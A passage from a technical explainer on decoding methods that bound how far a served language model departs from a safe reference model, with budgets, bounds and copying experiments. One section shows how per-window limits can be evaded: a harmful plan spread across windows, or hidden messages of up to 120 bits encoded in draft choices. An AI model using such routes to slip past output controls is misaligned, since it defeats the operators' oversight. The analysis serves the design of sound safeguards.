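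The team defined high protection as closing at least 75% of the copying gap, and compared the best quality each method achieved at that level. For the token-level pair, anchored decoding scored 0.53 for factuality and 4.02 for fluency, about the same as Llama 3.1 70B alone. TokenSwap, which uses a small model's probabilities for common words such as "the", scored 0.44 and 3.77. CP-Fuse scored 0.20 and 3.21, but Abad and colleagues designed it for two models with separate training data, and the team applied it to one safe and one risky model. The five byte-level pairs scored 0.48 to 0.56 for factuality and 4.23 to 4.46 for fluency.

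The abstract describes the result as closing up to 75% of the gap, but for the token-level pair many settings closed more. Averaging the six measures gives:

| k (nats per token) | Total budget (nats) | Copying gap closed | Factuality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model alone | 0 | 100% | 0.09 | 3.02 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100% | 0.24 | 3.52 |
| 1.5 | 300 | 100% | 0.48 | 3.86 |
| 3 | 600 | 94% | 0.53 | 4.01 |
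| 5 | 1,000 | 80% | 0.53 | 4.02 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 55% | 0.54 | 4.02 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 3% | 0.54 | 4.05 |
| Stronger model alone | – | 0% | 0.52 | 4.04 |

The best settings are between 1.5 and 3 nats per token, which remove nearly all the copying and keep most of the quality. At k = 1.5, the blend solved 48.8% of programming problems, compared with 50.6% for Llama and 1.8% for TinyComma. These budgets are still too large to certify the typical protected passage, whose surprisal is about 205 nats.

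The method also suppresses some legitimate knowledge, because a log-ratio can be large either when the stronger model has memorized a novel or when it has learned a fact that the reference model has not. As k rose, factuality recovered quickly for biographies of well-known people and more slowly for those of obscure people.

### Schedules and divergences

He and colleagues tested several parts of the design on the token-level pair. A fixed allowance with no saving gave a worse trade-off between copying and quality than the running allowance. So did making the whole budget available at the start, which meant using the stronger model until the budget ran out and then switching to the reference model. That schedule uses the budget freely at the beginning of a response, where copying is most common. Removing the debt made the results slightly worse. Choosing one model at each step instead of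 blending the two also made them worse.

The team also replaced KL divergence with max-divergence. The best distribution then has a different form:

q_t(v) = min(u · m_t(v), e^(A_t) · p_t(v)),

where the scale factor u makes the probabilities sum to 1. This caps every token at e^(A_t) times its reference probability and gives the excess to tokens still below their caps. With an allowance of 0.5 nats, the memorized word in the example can have a probability of at most 0.08, instead of 0.38 under KL. The largest log-ratios of the steps add up to at most K, so the result is a max-divergence certificate. In the experiments this version had a better trade-off for fluency and a worse one for factuality.

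He and colleagues prefer KL for copyright because courts consider substantial similarity, not whether one token was unusually likely. The argument is weaker for rare and serious harms, where the system's average behavior matters less than its worst output.

Vijayavallabh tested a variant of the max-divergence version that uses less of the budget. It caps the largest log-ratio at each step but subtracts only the log-ratio of the token drawn, so a token that is less likely than under the reference model adds to the remaining budget. The certificate remains valid because the subtracted amounts sum to the log-ratio of the text itself. With a total of 83 nats over 200 tokens, however, evaluation by a language model showed no reliable improvement over the reference model.

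### A tight cap in both directions

With a much smaller limit, almost no output comes near the largest possible log-ratio. Suppose that in every context the served distribution changes the probability of every token by a factor between e^−c and e^c, so every r_t lies between −c and c. With c = 0.01, no token becomes more than about 1% more or less likely, though the largest possible log-ratio over 10,000 tokens is still 100 nats.

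To reach 100 nats, every token drawn would have to be one whose probability had increased. Since probabilities sum to 1, some must decrease when others increase, and the lower limit keeps those tokens in play. Formally, the average of e^(−r_t) under the served distribution is

Σ_v q_t(v) · p_t(v)/q_t(v) = Σ_v p_t(v) = 1.

Because the logarithm is concave, the average of r_t is largest under this constraint when r_t takes only the values c and −c. If w is the probability of c, then w · e^(−c) + (1 − w) · e^c = 1, which gives w = e^c/(1 + e^c). The average log-ratio is therefore at most

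c · (2w − 1) = c · (e^c − 1)/(e^c + 1) ≤ c²/2.

For c = 0.01, w is 0.5025, so each token is nearly a fair coin flip between adding and subtracting 0.01 nats. The average gain is at most 0.00005 nats per token, or 0.5 nats over 10,000 tokens. The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality for martingales, with a range of 2c, then gives

R_T ≤ c²T/2 + c · √(2T · ln(1/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ.

With δ = 10^−6, the second term is 5.3 nats and the total is about 5.8 instead of 100. This result is called advanced composition in differential privacy, the study of how to limit the effect of one person's data on the results of many queries. As with the earlier martingale bounds, tokens may depend on one another, but the cap must hold in every context.

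Advanced composition needs the lower limit. Truncated sampling, for example, lacks one. If it discards 1% of the reference model's probability at each step, every token drawn adds 0.01 nats, so the total always reaches about 100 nats after 10,000 tokens. The max-divergence version of anchored decoding limits increases but not decreases, so advanced composition does not improve its worst-case guarantee.

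The saving also gradually disappears as the cap c grows. With c = 1, the average gain can reach 0.46 nats per token, so the ceiling over 1,000 tokens at δ = 10^−6 is about 630 nats, compared with a worst case of 1,000.

### The added failure probability

The smaller ceiling changes the form of the certificate. Write K′ for the ceiling that R_T exceeds with probability at most δ. An event E can happen in an output below the ceiling or in one above it. The first part has a probability of at most e^(K′) · p(E | x), and the second at most δ, so

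q(E | x) ≤ e^(K′) · p(E | x) + δ.

Vyas and colleagues obtain a bound of the same form for KL divergence and compare it with the version of differential privacy that allows a small probability of failure, δ. This δ matters because the outputs whose likelihood ratio exceeds the ceiling could be exactly the harmful ones.

If the reference model produces a harm once in a trillion responses, the first term in the example is about 3 × 10^−10 while δ is 10^−6. Nearly all of the bound comes from δ, so the certificate is about 3,000 times weaker than the first term alone. A smaller δ fixes this at little cost:

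| Failure probability δ | Ceiling K′ (nats) | Bound for a one-in-a-trillion harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−6 | 5.8 | 1 × 10^−6 |
| 10^−9 | 6.9 | 2 × 10^−9 |
| 10^−12 | 7.9 | 3 × 10^−9 |
| 0 (worst case) | 100 | 1 (vacuous) |

Reducing δ by a factor of a million raises the ceiling by only 2.2 nats, because δ appears under a square root and a logarithm. An operator should therefore choose δ separately for each harm, near or below the first term. The failure probability also adds up over responses, so at δ = 10^−6 the certificate allows an average of one failure per million responses.

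### How fast the cap must shrink

To keep the worst-case total at K, the cap has to be K/T. Advanced composition allows a larger cap. If c = a/√T, then T cancels from both terms of the ceiling, which becomes a²/2 + a · √(2 · ln(1/δ)). Setting this equal to K and solving for a gives

c = [√(2 · ln(1/δ) + 2K) − √(2 · ln(1/δ))] / √T.

For a total of 6 nats and δ = 10^−6:

| Tokens | Cap with a worst-case guarantee | Cap with advanced composition |
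|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| 10,000 | 0.0006 | 0.010 |
| 100,000 | 0.00006 | 0.0033 |

When the output becomes ten times longer, the cap has to fall by a factor of about 3.2 instead of 10, but this still brings the served model closer to the reference model at each step. At every length in the last column, the KL divergence of the whole output is at most 0.54 nats, which is less than the average divergence between TinyComma and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a single token.

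Under a cap this small, an operator can make slight adjustments to a reference model but cannot give users most of a much stronger model's abilities. To enforce the cap with a geometric blend, the operator could choose θ so that θ times the range of the raw log-ratios is at most c. If the raw log-ratios run from −23 to 23 nats and c is 0.01, θ can be at most about 0.0002.

### Few large departures or many tiny ones

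Every method with a fixed total budget faces a similar constraint. Let N_ε be the number of steps at which the served distribution diverges from the reference model by more than ε nats. Vijayavallabh proves that if the KL divergence of the whole output is at most K, then

E_q[N_ε] ≤ K/ε.

Each step that departs by more than ε adds more than ε to the sum d_1 + … + d_T. The average of that sum is at most K, so the average number of such steps is at most K/ε. With K = 10, an average of at most 20 steps can depart by more than half a nat, which is 10% of a 200-token response but 0.2% of a 10,000-token one. The model could instead depart slightly at every step, by 0.001 nats each over 10,000 tokens.

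The constraint is severe for budgets small enough to give a strong KL certificate. The budget of about 1.5 nats calculated earlier keeps a typical 50-token protected window to below 1% of responses. With that budget, fewer than two steps on average can depart by more than 1 nat.

Changing the schedule changes where these departures occur but does not permit more of them. Vijayavallabh made a total of 4.16 nats available from the first token. One language-model judge rated the results slightly better than the reference model's, and another rated them slightly worse.

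A few departures could still be valuable in the right places. In the Qwen experiments, a small fraction of the trained model's tokens recovered most of its advantage. But a fixed percentage of positions means more positions in a longer output, so the budget has to grow unless the number of critical choices stays the same. The decoder also has to identify those choices using only the next-token distributions, which don't show how each continuation would turn out.

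### The cost of imitation

Anchored decoding uses the stronger model unchanged whenever it fits within the allowance, without trying to identify the most valuable departures. Each such step adds the full divergence between the two models. Vijayavallabh proves that the total KL divergence is therefore at least the average sum of these per-step divergences, whether or not imitating the stronger model improves the answer. When the models would choose different words, the divergence is the same whether the stronger model's choice is much better or only equally good.

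On ordinary text, this imitation requires 0.857 nats per token, as measured for TinyComma and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The limit constrained 95.4% of steps at k = 0.1, about half at k = 0.5, 0.01% at k = 10, and none at k = 20.

Good answers do not necessarily require such a large KL divergence from the reference model. A language-model judge preferred the reference model's own answer to the stronger model's, in both orders of presentation, on 2.2% of prompts. If a system could return only such answers, its KL divergence would be about −ln 0.022, or 3.8 nats. Anchored decoding at k = 20 had a divergence of 171 nats, 45 times as much, and only matched the stronger model.

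Choosing among the reference model's drafts requires a smaller departure, which does not grow with length as long as the reference model sometimes writes a successful answer on its own. If the task requires one exact long string that the reference model would almost never produce, the required departure grows with length for any method. Choosing among drafts therefore has the advantage only on tasks that the reference model can already do.

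Whether a low k improves on the reference model at all depends on the sampling settings. At k = 0.5 and temperature 1.0, Vijayavallabh found no measurable improvement in the judge's ratings. The ratings improved clearly with the same models at temperature 0.7 and a repetition penalty, the settings that He and colleagues used.

### Linear compute and measured protection

Anchored decoding avoids the exponential compute of whole-response methods. Each token takes one pass through each model, so a response ten times longer takes about ten times as many passes. The method has no acceptance test and never has to abstain. With TinyComma and Llama 3.1 70B, He and colleagues estimate that the smaller model adds only 2.6% to the arithmetic. Measured generation was 1.1 times slower than with Llama alone.

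The byte-level version was 1.5 times slower per byte for the same pair and took 3.6 seconds to produce the first byte. Most of that delay came from calculating the debt. Without the debt, the first byte took 0.19 seconds and generation was 1.2 times slower, but the trade-off between copying and quality was slightly worse.

Measured copying also falls at budgets for which the certificate is vacuous, such as 3 nats per token. An operator can reasonably use this setting to reduce copying, but the evidence for its safety then comes from the experiments, which cover 200-token responses to the tested prompts. Using it for 2,000-token responses would require new tests as well as a total budget ten times larger.

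## Working in blocks or windows

An operator can also generate a response in blocks of b consecutive tokens and check each block before starting the next. Sampling then takes far less computation, because a bad passage means discarding one block instead of a complete draft. The log-ratios still add up across blocks. A separate bound on each short window of text can stay the same size regardless of response length, but it covers only harms that fit inside a window.

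### Cheaper sampling of the same distribution

In the two-symbol example, sampling exactly from q with drafts from the fair-coin model takes 1.2^T draws on average, or about e^182 for a response of 1,000 symbols. Suppose the system instead works in blocks of 20 symbols and redraws only the current block after a rejection. The largest likelihood ratio of a 20-symbol block is 1.2^20, so each block takes about 38 draws on average. Fifty blocks take about 1,900 draws, or 38,000 symbols. For any block length b, the system generates T · 1.2^b symbols on average. This number grows linearly with the length of the response and exponentially only with the length of a block.

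Users get the same distribution either way, because each accepted block follows q's distribution given the text so far, and by the chain rule the whole response then follows q. The largest log-ratio for one block is 3.65 nats, which adds up over 50 blocks to the same 182 nats as before.

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) explain in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that the computation needed to reject whole outputs generally depends on the largest likelihood ratio of any output, while the computation needed to reject individual steps depends on the largest ratio at any single step, multiplied by the number of steps. Even if no step has a ratio above 2, an output of H steps can have a ratio of 2^H.

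### Splitting a fixed budget

To tighten the certificate, the operator has to bring the served distribution closer to the reference model. Suppose the total budget is ln 64, or 4.16 nats, which is enough to choose one of 64 complete drafts from the reference model. Dividing it evenly among 50 blocks leaves 0.083 nats for each. Choosing between two drafts uses ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so the operator could make such a choice in only six of the 50 blocks. With two blocks, the operator could choose from eight drafts for each, and with three blocks, from four drafts for each.

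Rejection sampling has a similar trade-off. Let q write the drafts in the two-symbol example, and accept each block with probability min(1, p(block)/q(block)), retrying until one passes. Each block then adds minus the logarithm of its acceptance rate to the budget. For a response of 1,000 symbols:

| Block length | Acceptance rate per block | Symbols generated | Total budget (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
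| 1 | 90% | 1,100 | 105 |
| 10 | 74% | 1,300 | 30 |
| 20 | 66% | 1,500 | 21 |
| 100 | 31% | 3,200 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 0.14% | 700,000 | 7 |

Longer blocks need less budget because positive and negative log-ratios can cancel within a block before the system tests it. With independent blocks and this acceptance rule, splitting an output never lowers the budget it needs. This is because the smaller of two products is at least the product of the smaller factors, so the overlap of whole outputs is at least the product of the blocks' overlaps.

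Blocks of 100 symbols are a good compromise here, since they reduce the amount of text generated by a factor of more than 200 and add only about 5 nats to the budget. But the budget is proportional to the number of blocks, so at 10,000 symbols it would be 116 nats. Abstaining at the first rejected block would keep the budget at zero, but the system would finish only about one in 100,000 responses of 1,000 symbols, compared with one in 700 when it tests whole drafts.

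### Selection in installments

Vijayavallabh analyzes a method in which the reference model writes all the text and the system only chooses among its drafts:

1. Draw n continuations of up to b tokens from the reference model, given the text served so far.
2. Score them in any way and serve one.
3. Draw n new continuations of the longer text, and repeat until the response ends.

The system can serve a particular block only if at least one of the n drafts is that block. Each draft is that block with probability p(block | text so far), so

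q(block | text so far) ≤ n · p(block | text so far).

This holds for any scoring rule, including one that uses the stronger model. A response of T tokens has at most ⌈T/b⌉ blocks (T/b rounded up), and multiplying their bounds gives

q(y | x) ≤ n^⌈T/b⌉ · p(y | x), which is a budget of K = ⌈T/b⌉ · ln n.

The system has to generate new drafts for every block. A scorer may complete each candidate to see how the response could end, but the system must then discard those completions. If it chose a completion for its high score and used the next part as the next block, that block would not be one of n fresh draws, and the bound could fail.

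A window of w tokens touches at most ⌈w/b⌉ + 1 blocks, and only those blocks affect its bound. Given the served text up to the last block boundary at or before the start of the window, any event inside the window is therefore at most n^(⌈w/b⌉+1) times as likely as under the reference model. With n = 64 drafts per block and b = 10 tokens per block, a 50-token window touches at most six blocks, so its bound is 24.95 nats at any response length. The bound for the whole response is 83.18 nats at 200 tokens and 416 nats at 1,000.

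### A counterexample inside a block

In an earlier draft, Vijayavallabh conditioned the window bound on all the text before the window, including earlier tokens in the current block. A reviewer disproved that version using a block of two tokens, each 0 or 1.

The system draws two drafts. It serves 11 if either draft is 11, otherwise 00 if either draft is 00, and 10 only if both drafts are 10. The probabilities are:

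| Output | Reference model | Served distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.999999 | 0.999999998 |
| 10 | 9.99 × 10^−7 | 1.0 × 10^−12 |
| 11 | 1.0 × 10^−9 | 2.0 × 10^−9 |

The served distribution makes no output more than twice as likely as the reference model does, so the whole-block bound holds. But when the first token is 1, the reference model produces another 1 0.1% of the time, while the served distribution does so 99.95% of the time. That ratio is 999.5, whereas the earlier bound would have limited it to 4.

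The selection rule almost never selects 10, so an initial 1 is about 500 times rarer than under the reference model and is nearly always followed by another 1. More extreme probabilities can make the ratio arbitrarily large, so no bound that depends only on n, b and w can hold from the middle of a block. The bound from the block boundary still holds because it also accounts for how rare the first token is.

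### Limiting every window

A token-by-token decoder can give a window guarantee that holds after any served text. Vijayavallabh built one by modifying anchored decoding. The operator chooses a window length of w tokens and a limit of W nats. At each step, the decoder takes every run of up to w − 1 tokens that ends just before the next token and sums the log-ratios within each run. It subtracts the largest sum from W, or subtracts nothing if all the sums are negative. The result is the largest log-ratio the next token may have.

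Adding a permitted token to any recent run therefore keeps the run's sum at or below W, so every span of up to w tokens is at most e^W times as likely as under the reference model, given all the served text before the span.

This prevents the decoder from accumulating unused budget during predictable filler. In the earlier example, anchored decoding at 0.5 nats per token could recite a 50-token passage with a surprisal of 150 nats after enough filler. A windowed limit of 25 nats per 50 tokens allows the same average rate but keeps the probability of reciting the passage from any given position below about 10^−54, however much filler comes first.

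The windowed limit largely avoids the problem of length for exact copying. A response of 1,000 tokens has 951 positions where a 50-token passage could begin. Suppose the passage has a surprisal of at least 159.8 nats after any text the system might serve. With W = 40, the probability that it appears anywhere is at most 951 · e^(40 − 159.8), or about 10^−49. At 10,000 tokens the bound is still about 10^−48. The total budget grows from 800 nats to 8,000 over the same range, and both exceed 159.8, so the whole-output certificate is vacuous for this passage at either length. The assumption about surprisal fails if the prompt supplies the passage, since the reference model may then copy it too.

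The guarantees for windowed limits and installments are not comparable, even when both allow 24.95 nats per 50-token window, because the windowed limit holds after any served text, while the installment bound can fail after an unlikely start to a block. An operator can instead compare their max-divergence budgets for the whole output. Over 200 tokens, these are 99.81 nats for the windowed limit and 83.18 nats for 10-token installments.

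### Measured results for installments

Vijayavallabh tested installments on 500 ordinary prompts with TinyComma-1.8B as the reference model. TinyComma completed each candidate to a full response of up to 200 tokens, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored the result. Another language model then compared the served response with one by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in both orders. A win counted as 1 and a tie as one half, and the gain is the increase in the average score over TinyComma alone:

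| Block length | Drafts per block | Total budget (nats) | Budget per 50-token window | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (no split) | 64 | 4.16 | 4.16 | 0.125 |
| 50 | 64 | 16.64 | 8.32 | 0.129 |
| 25 | 64 | 33.27 | 12.48 | 0.150 |
| 10 | 64 | 83.18 | 24.95 | 0.167 |
| 100 | 8 | 4.16 | 4.16 | 0.062 |
| 67 | 4 | 4.16 | 2.77 | 0.043 |
| 34 | 2 | 4.16 | 2.08 | 0.037 |

With 64 drafts per block, 10-token blocks beat a single choice among 64 complete drafts by 0.042, and by 0.044 in a repeat with new drafts. The main judge gave the same verdict in both orders on only about a third of items, but a more consistent second judge also preferred the short blocks. However, the short blocks used 20 times the total budget, and completing every candidate means generating up to 134,400 tokens per response, compared with 12,800 for 64 complete drafts.

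With the same total budget of 4.16 nats, splitting the choice made the results worse in all three tests. Two choices, each among eight drafts, gained half as much as one choice among 64.

Installments also did worse in a test with a 1,000-token cap and eight drafts per 100-token block. They gained 0.019, not reliably different from zero, while one choice among 64 complete drafts gained 0.063 with a fifth of the total budget. Only a third of the responses chosen from the 64 complete drafts were longer than 200 tokens, so the test is weak evidence about tasks that need long answers. It also does not show how 64 drafts per block would perform at that length.

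Installments compare better with other methods that use a large total budget. At a total of 83.18 nats, they beat by 0.142 the max-divergence variant of anchored decoding that counts only the drawn token against the budget. They also beat a version of CP-k, the whole-response filter, by 0.121. That version sampled up to 64 Llama drafts and served the first that passed the filter, or a TinyComma draft if none did. A typical Llama draft had a log-ratio of 170 nats, so only 27% of prompts received a Llama draft.

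Vijayavallabh also let a model that had memorized 100 protected passages choose among 64 TinyComma drafts for each 10-token block. The system reproduced no near-verbatim runs of 20 words or more from the passages, while the memorizing model alone reproduced 39% of their words in such runs.

### Measured results for windowed limits

For the windowed limit, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was the stronger model in the quality tests, and a model trained to memorize protected passages took its place in the copying tests:

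| Limit per 50 tokens (nats) | Steps limited | Gain | Memorized text reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.16 | 100% | 0.012 | 0% |
| 24.95 | 69% | 0.038 | 0% |
| 40 | 38% | 0.038 | 0% |
| 125 | 0.08% | 0.080 | 10.6% |
| Memorizing model alone | – | – | 49.5% |

In the same round of judging, 10-token installments gained 0.158. But the ranking depends on how the operator runs Llama, whose answers were much better when it received prompts in its chat format. With that format, a windowed limit of 125 nats beat choosing one of 64 complete TinyComma drafts by 0.160. At 40 nats, one judge preferred the windowed limit and the other found no reliable difference.

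The 125-nat limit keeps the probability of a typical exact 50-token window below about 10^−15 at any one position, but the system reproduced 10.6% of the memorized text because the copying measure counts runs of 20 words. A run of that length is about 27 tokens and has a surprisal of roughly 85 nats, so the limit does not rule it out. Measured copying first exceeded 1% at a limit of 80 nats. An operator should therefore set W by the shortest passage that needs protection, even if that passage is much shorter than the window.

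Near-copies are harder to certify because nobody can calculate their total probability under the reference model directly. If an operator estimates it by sampling and finds no near-copies, then with a limit of 40 nats the operator needs more than 3e^40 samples (about 7 × 10^17) to bring the bound on the served model below 1.

### Prefixes with no safe ending

When a system checks one block at a time, every block can pass even though the response no longer has a good way to end. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, give the example of a rule that no word may have more than five letters. A model can write "a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but it cannot then finish the word "mortgage".

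Suppose a reference model starts half its responses with opening A and half with opening B. Its responses end acceptably 90% of the time after A and 1% of the time after B, and both openings pass their own check. Testing whole responses accepts 45.5% of them, and 99% of those accepted begin with A. A system that accepts the opening first keeps B half the time, and after B it needs an average of 100 draws to find an acceptable ending.

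Losing lookahead also weakens the certificate. With whole-response testing, no response is more than 1/0.455 (about 2.2) times as likely as under the reference model, which is a budget of 0.79 nats. With separate blocks, acceptable responses that begin with B become 100 times as likely, so the budget is 4.6 nats.

In Vijayavallabh's tests, completing the drafts provided the missing lookahead. When Qwen scored 50-token candidates that were left incomplete, the median response had only 23 words, and the gain fell from 0.129 to 0.090.

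If the operator knew the exact probability of an acceptable ending after every prefix, block-by-block sampling would match whole-response testing. The system would multiply each candidate block's reference probability by the chance of an acceptable ending after that block, then rescale the results to sum to one. Rohatgi and colleagues call the chance of an acceptable ending after a prefix that prefix's value. Exact values are usually as hard to compute as the original problem, so developers train a model to estimate them from completed drafts.

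Small errors in those estimates can accumulate. In an example by Rohatgi and colleagues, a model chooses uniformly among the symbols *a*, *b* and *c*, and an output is acceptable if it contains no *c*. The correct filtered distribution gives *a* and *b* equal probability. If the estimated value is 10% too high after every *a*, the system chooses *a* 52.4% of the time. The total variation distance from the correct distribution is about 0.19 for outputs of 100 symbols, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000.

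### Weighting and resampling

*Sequential Monte Carlo* keeps several partial drafts and moves computation away from those that are unlikely to end well. A basic version takes these steps:

1. Start N partial drafts and extend each by one token or block.
2. Weight each draft by its new estimated value divided by its previous one.
3. Draw N drafts from the current set, with replacement, in proportion to their weights. This usually duplicates promising drafts and drops poor ones.
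4. Repeat until the drafts are complete, then return one at random in proportion to the final weights.

In the example with two openings, drafts that begin with A would get 90 times the weight of those that begin with B, so nearly all drafts would begin with A after resampling. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², to track how unequal the weights w have become. With five drafts of each opening, the effective sample size is about 5.1, compared with 10 if the weights were equal.

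*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) requires that a check give a prefix zero weight only if every completion of that prefix would also fail, so that no draft is ruled out while it can still recover. A partial draft whose log-ratio is above a whole-response threshold usually does not meet this condition, because later tokens can bring the log-ratio back below the threshold.

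Lipkin and colleagues use token-level rejection sampling to weight drafts. Let Z be the probability that the next token passes its check. A small Z suggests that the draft has reached a dead end, so the system multiplies the draft's weight by an estimate of Z.

To estimate Z, the system keeps sampling until a second token passes, although it outputs only the first. If it rejected r tokens in total, 1/(r + 1) is an unbiased estimate. Lipkin and colleagues' adaptive version is faster because it never draws a rejected token twice. It adjusts the estimate for the probability of the tokens it has removed. Both versions avoid checking the whole vocabulary, which can exceed 100,000 tokens.

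A guarantee can require many drafts. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, analyze an output of H steps in which the target distribution never makes a step more than twice as likely as the original model does. They show that with N drafts, the total variation distance from the target is at most H · √(2/N), even with perfect value estimates. By this bound, keeping the error to 10% over 50 blocks requires 500,000 drafts. The true requirement may be lower, but they prove that N must grow at least as fast as √H.

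A variant by Golowich and colleagues uses rejection sampling to fill each place in the next set of drafts. It needs only one draft when the value estimates are perfect. When the estimates are wrong by a constant factor, any method that never looks ahead needs more drafts as length grows, though the proved minimum grows very slowly.

Small numbers of drafts can still help in practice. On most problems in a mathematics benchmark, sequential Monte Carlo with 32 drafts was at least as reliable as choosing the best of 32 independent solutions. Better estimates of the target distribution did not consistently produce more correct answers, so accuracy on such tasks is not good evidence that the sampling error is small.

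A small total variation distance also does not cap the likelihood ratio of a rare harm. The ratio is bounded if the reference model writes all the extensions, because each round of resampling from N drafts can multiply an output's probability by at most N. With 32 drafts per round and 50 rounds, the log of the ratio is at most 50 · ln 32, or about 173 nats.

### Backtracking and abstention

Another remedy is to let the system erase text. VGB, an algorithm by Rohatgi and colleagues, moves randomly forward and backward through partial responses. At each step, it leaves the text unchanged with probability one half. Otherwise, it either adds a token or block, favoring continuations with high estimated values, or deletes the last one. Deletion is more likely when the possible continuations have a low average estimated value compared with the current text.

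If the value estimates are correct to within a constant factor and the system can test finished responses exactly, VGB's output converges to the distribution that whole-response testing would produce. The number of steps grows roughly as H² to H³, where H is the number of blocks. For 50 blocks, that is about 2,500 to 125,000 steps before constant and logarithmic factors, compared with 50 without backtracking.

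The remaining error δ can be very small because the number of steps grows only with ln(1/δ). If the target distribution has a budget of K nats, the certificate is e^K · p(E | x) + δ, so an operator can set δ below the probability of the harm in question. Backtracking does not reduce K. If only a fraction ν of the reference model's responses pass the test, serving only those still requires a budget of ln(1/ν) nats.

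The experiments used short outputs. Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on bracket sequences of 32 tokens, among other tasks, and found that it balanced accuracy and variety better than block-by-block methods did. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) found that a simpler form of backtracking significantly reduced errors on 10,000 unfamiliar bracket prefixes.

For some prompts, no response passes. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) add abstention to the possible outputs before testing the whole response. Abstention has a small initial probability β and always passes, so the outputs that pass have a total initial probability of at least β. With β = 0.01, the system abstains about 2% of the time if half the model's responses pass, and 91% of the time if one in a thousand passes.

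Emmenegger and colleagues use this to control the average rate of false claims, but it also limits the likelihood ratio. Rescaling can multiply the original model's probability of any response by at most (1 − β)/β, which is 99 here, or 4.6 nats. This limit does not depend on length, provided the system samples the tested distribution exactly and applies the abstention option once to the whole response. Applying it to each block separately would allow another 4.6 nats with each block.

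### Harm spread over several windows

A window bound also limits copying of passages longer than the window, because a complete copy contains shorter pieces that the bound covers. It gives much weaker protection when the harm comes from combining many pieces.

Suppose a harmful plan has 20 steps of 50 tokens each, and the first token of each step determines the rest. At each step, the reference model chooses the harmful option with probability 2%, which is a surprisal of 3.9 nats. It therefore writes the whole plan with probability about 10^−34. A windowed limit of 4.16 nats per 50 tokens allows the served model to choose the harmful option every time, since no window contains more than one of these choices. The served model can then write the complete plan in every response without exceeding the limit.

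Hidden messages can also be spread across blocks. Choosing one of 64 drafts for each block can convey up to 6 bits per block, so 20 blocks can convey up to 120 bits, enough for a strong password. The window bound does not fall as the message gets longer, because each block conveys only a small part. For harms like these, the operator has to use the whole-output budget, which grows with every block.

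## Choosing among complete drafts from the reference model

When the system builds a response in blocks, the budget grows with length because each block requires a new choice. If the whole response is one block, the system chooses only once, and the budget no longer depends on length. The system draws n complete, independent drafts from the reference model and serves one of them unchanged. It can compare the drafts by any method, including using the stronger model.

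It can only serve an output that is among the drafts, so the argument for a single block now applies to the whole response:

q(y | x) ≤ n · p(y | x), and adding up over an event E gives q(E | x) ≤ n · p(E | x).

When a system samples n complete drafts from the reference model and returns one of them, no event becomes more than n times as likely as under the reference model, so the max-divergence budget is K = ln n. With 64 drafts, the budget is 4.16 nats, whether the response has ten tokens or 10,000. If the reference model writes a poison recipe once in a trillion responses, users get one at most 64 times in a trillion.

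The bound also covers a majority vote, a malicious scorer and a system that stops drawing early, as long as n is the maximum number of drafts. No factor smaller than n would work in general, because if the scorer picks a particular output whenever it appears, the system serves that output with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is close to np when p is small.

Unlike CP-k, the method has no acceptance rate that could raise the budget. Unlike consensus sampling, it never abstains, but the operator has to know which model is safe.

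### The smaller KL divergence

Most operators would serve the draft with the highest score, a method known as best-of-n sampling. Its KL divergence is smaller than ln n. Let u be the fraction of the reference model's outputs that score no higher than the served draft. For a single random draft, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n drafts its density is n · u^(n−1), so the log-ratio is ln n + (n − 1) · ln u. The average of ln u is then −1/n, which gives

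KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference model, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives 3.17 nats at n = 64. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. For example, if a model has two equally likely outputs, best-of-n can at most double the probability of the better one, so the KL divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is accurate when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the drafts, as with long texts.

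For rare harms, ln n is the more useful figure even though it is larger. The median protected 50-token window has a surprisal of 159.8 nats. A KL budget of 3.17 nats alone would allow this window in about 2% of responses, while the max-divergence budget of ln n = 4.16 nats limits the probability that a response opens with it to about 3 × 10^−68.

### Why the budget does not grow

The log-ratio of a served response is still the sum of its per-token log-ratios, but the sum stays small because every token comes from the reference model. The stronger model can only influence which draft the system serves. In anchored decoding, each token imitated from the stronger model adds to the sum, which reached 171 nats in a 200-token response.

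By the chain rule, the per-token divergences of best-of-64 from the reference model add up to at most 3.17 nats on average, so an average of at most about three tokens per output can diverge by more than 1 nat. A token-by-token decoder could produce the same distribution only if it had the information about possible endings that complete drafts provide.

Under a fixed budget, the choice also has less influence on each token as responses get longer. Suppose the fair-coin model in the two-symbol example writes 64 drafts and the system serves the one with the most As. That draft is typically about 62% As at 100 symbols, 54% at 1,000 and 51% at 10,000. The stronger model averages 60% As at every length.

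### Copying from clean and contaminated models

Vijayavallabh ran the same kind of copying test on complete drafts as on installments. A model that had memorized 100 protected passages again selected the draft to which it assigned the highest probability. With six reference models trained on openly licensed text, the system reproduced no near-verbatim runs of 20 words or more, even with 256 drafts. Because the test covered only 100 passages, the true rate of such copying could still be as high as 3% per passage, at 95% confidence.

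These results depend on the reference models being clean. Vijayavallabh also fine-tuned 12 reference models on the passages and counted a response as a copy if it reproduced at least 80% of a passage's words. Six of the models never produced a copy. For the other six, choosing among 64 drafts multiplied the copying rate by between 1 and 7. The sevenfold increase was from one passage in 100 to seven in 100, and when Vijayavallabh repeated the test with new drafts, the largest increase was threefold.

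The increases were far below the permitted factor of 64, partly because the copies came from only a few passages. For one model, 83 of the 100 passages had no copy among 256 drafts, so no scorer could have selected one.

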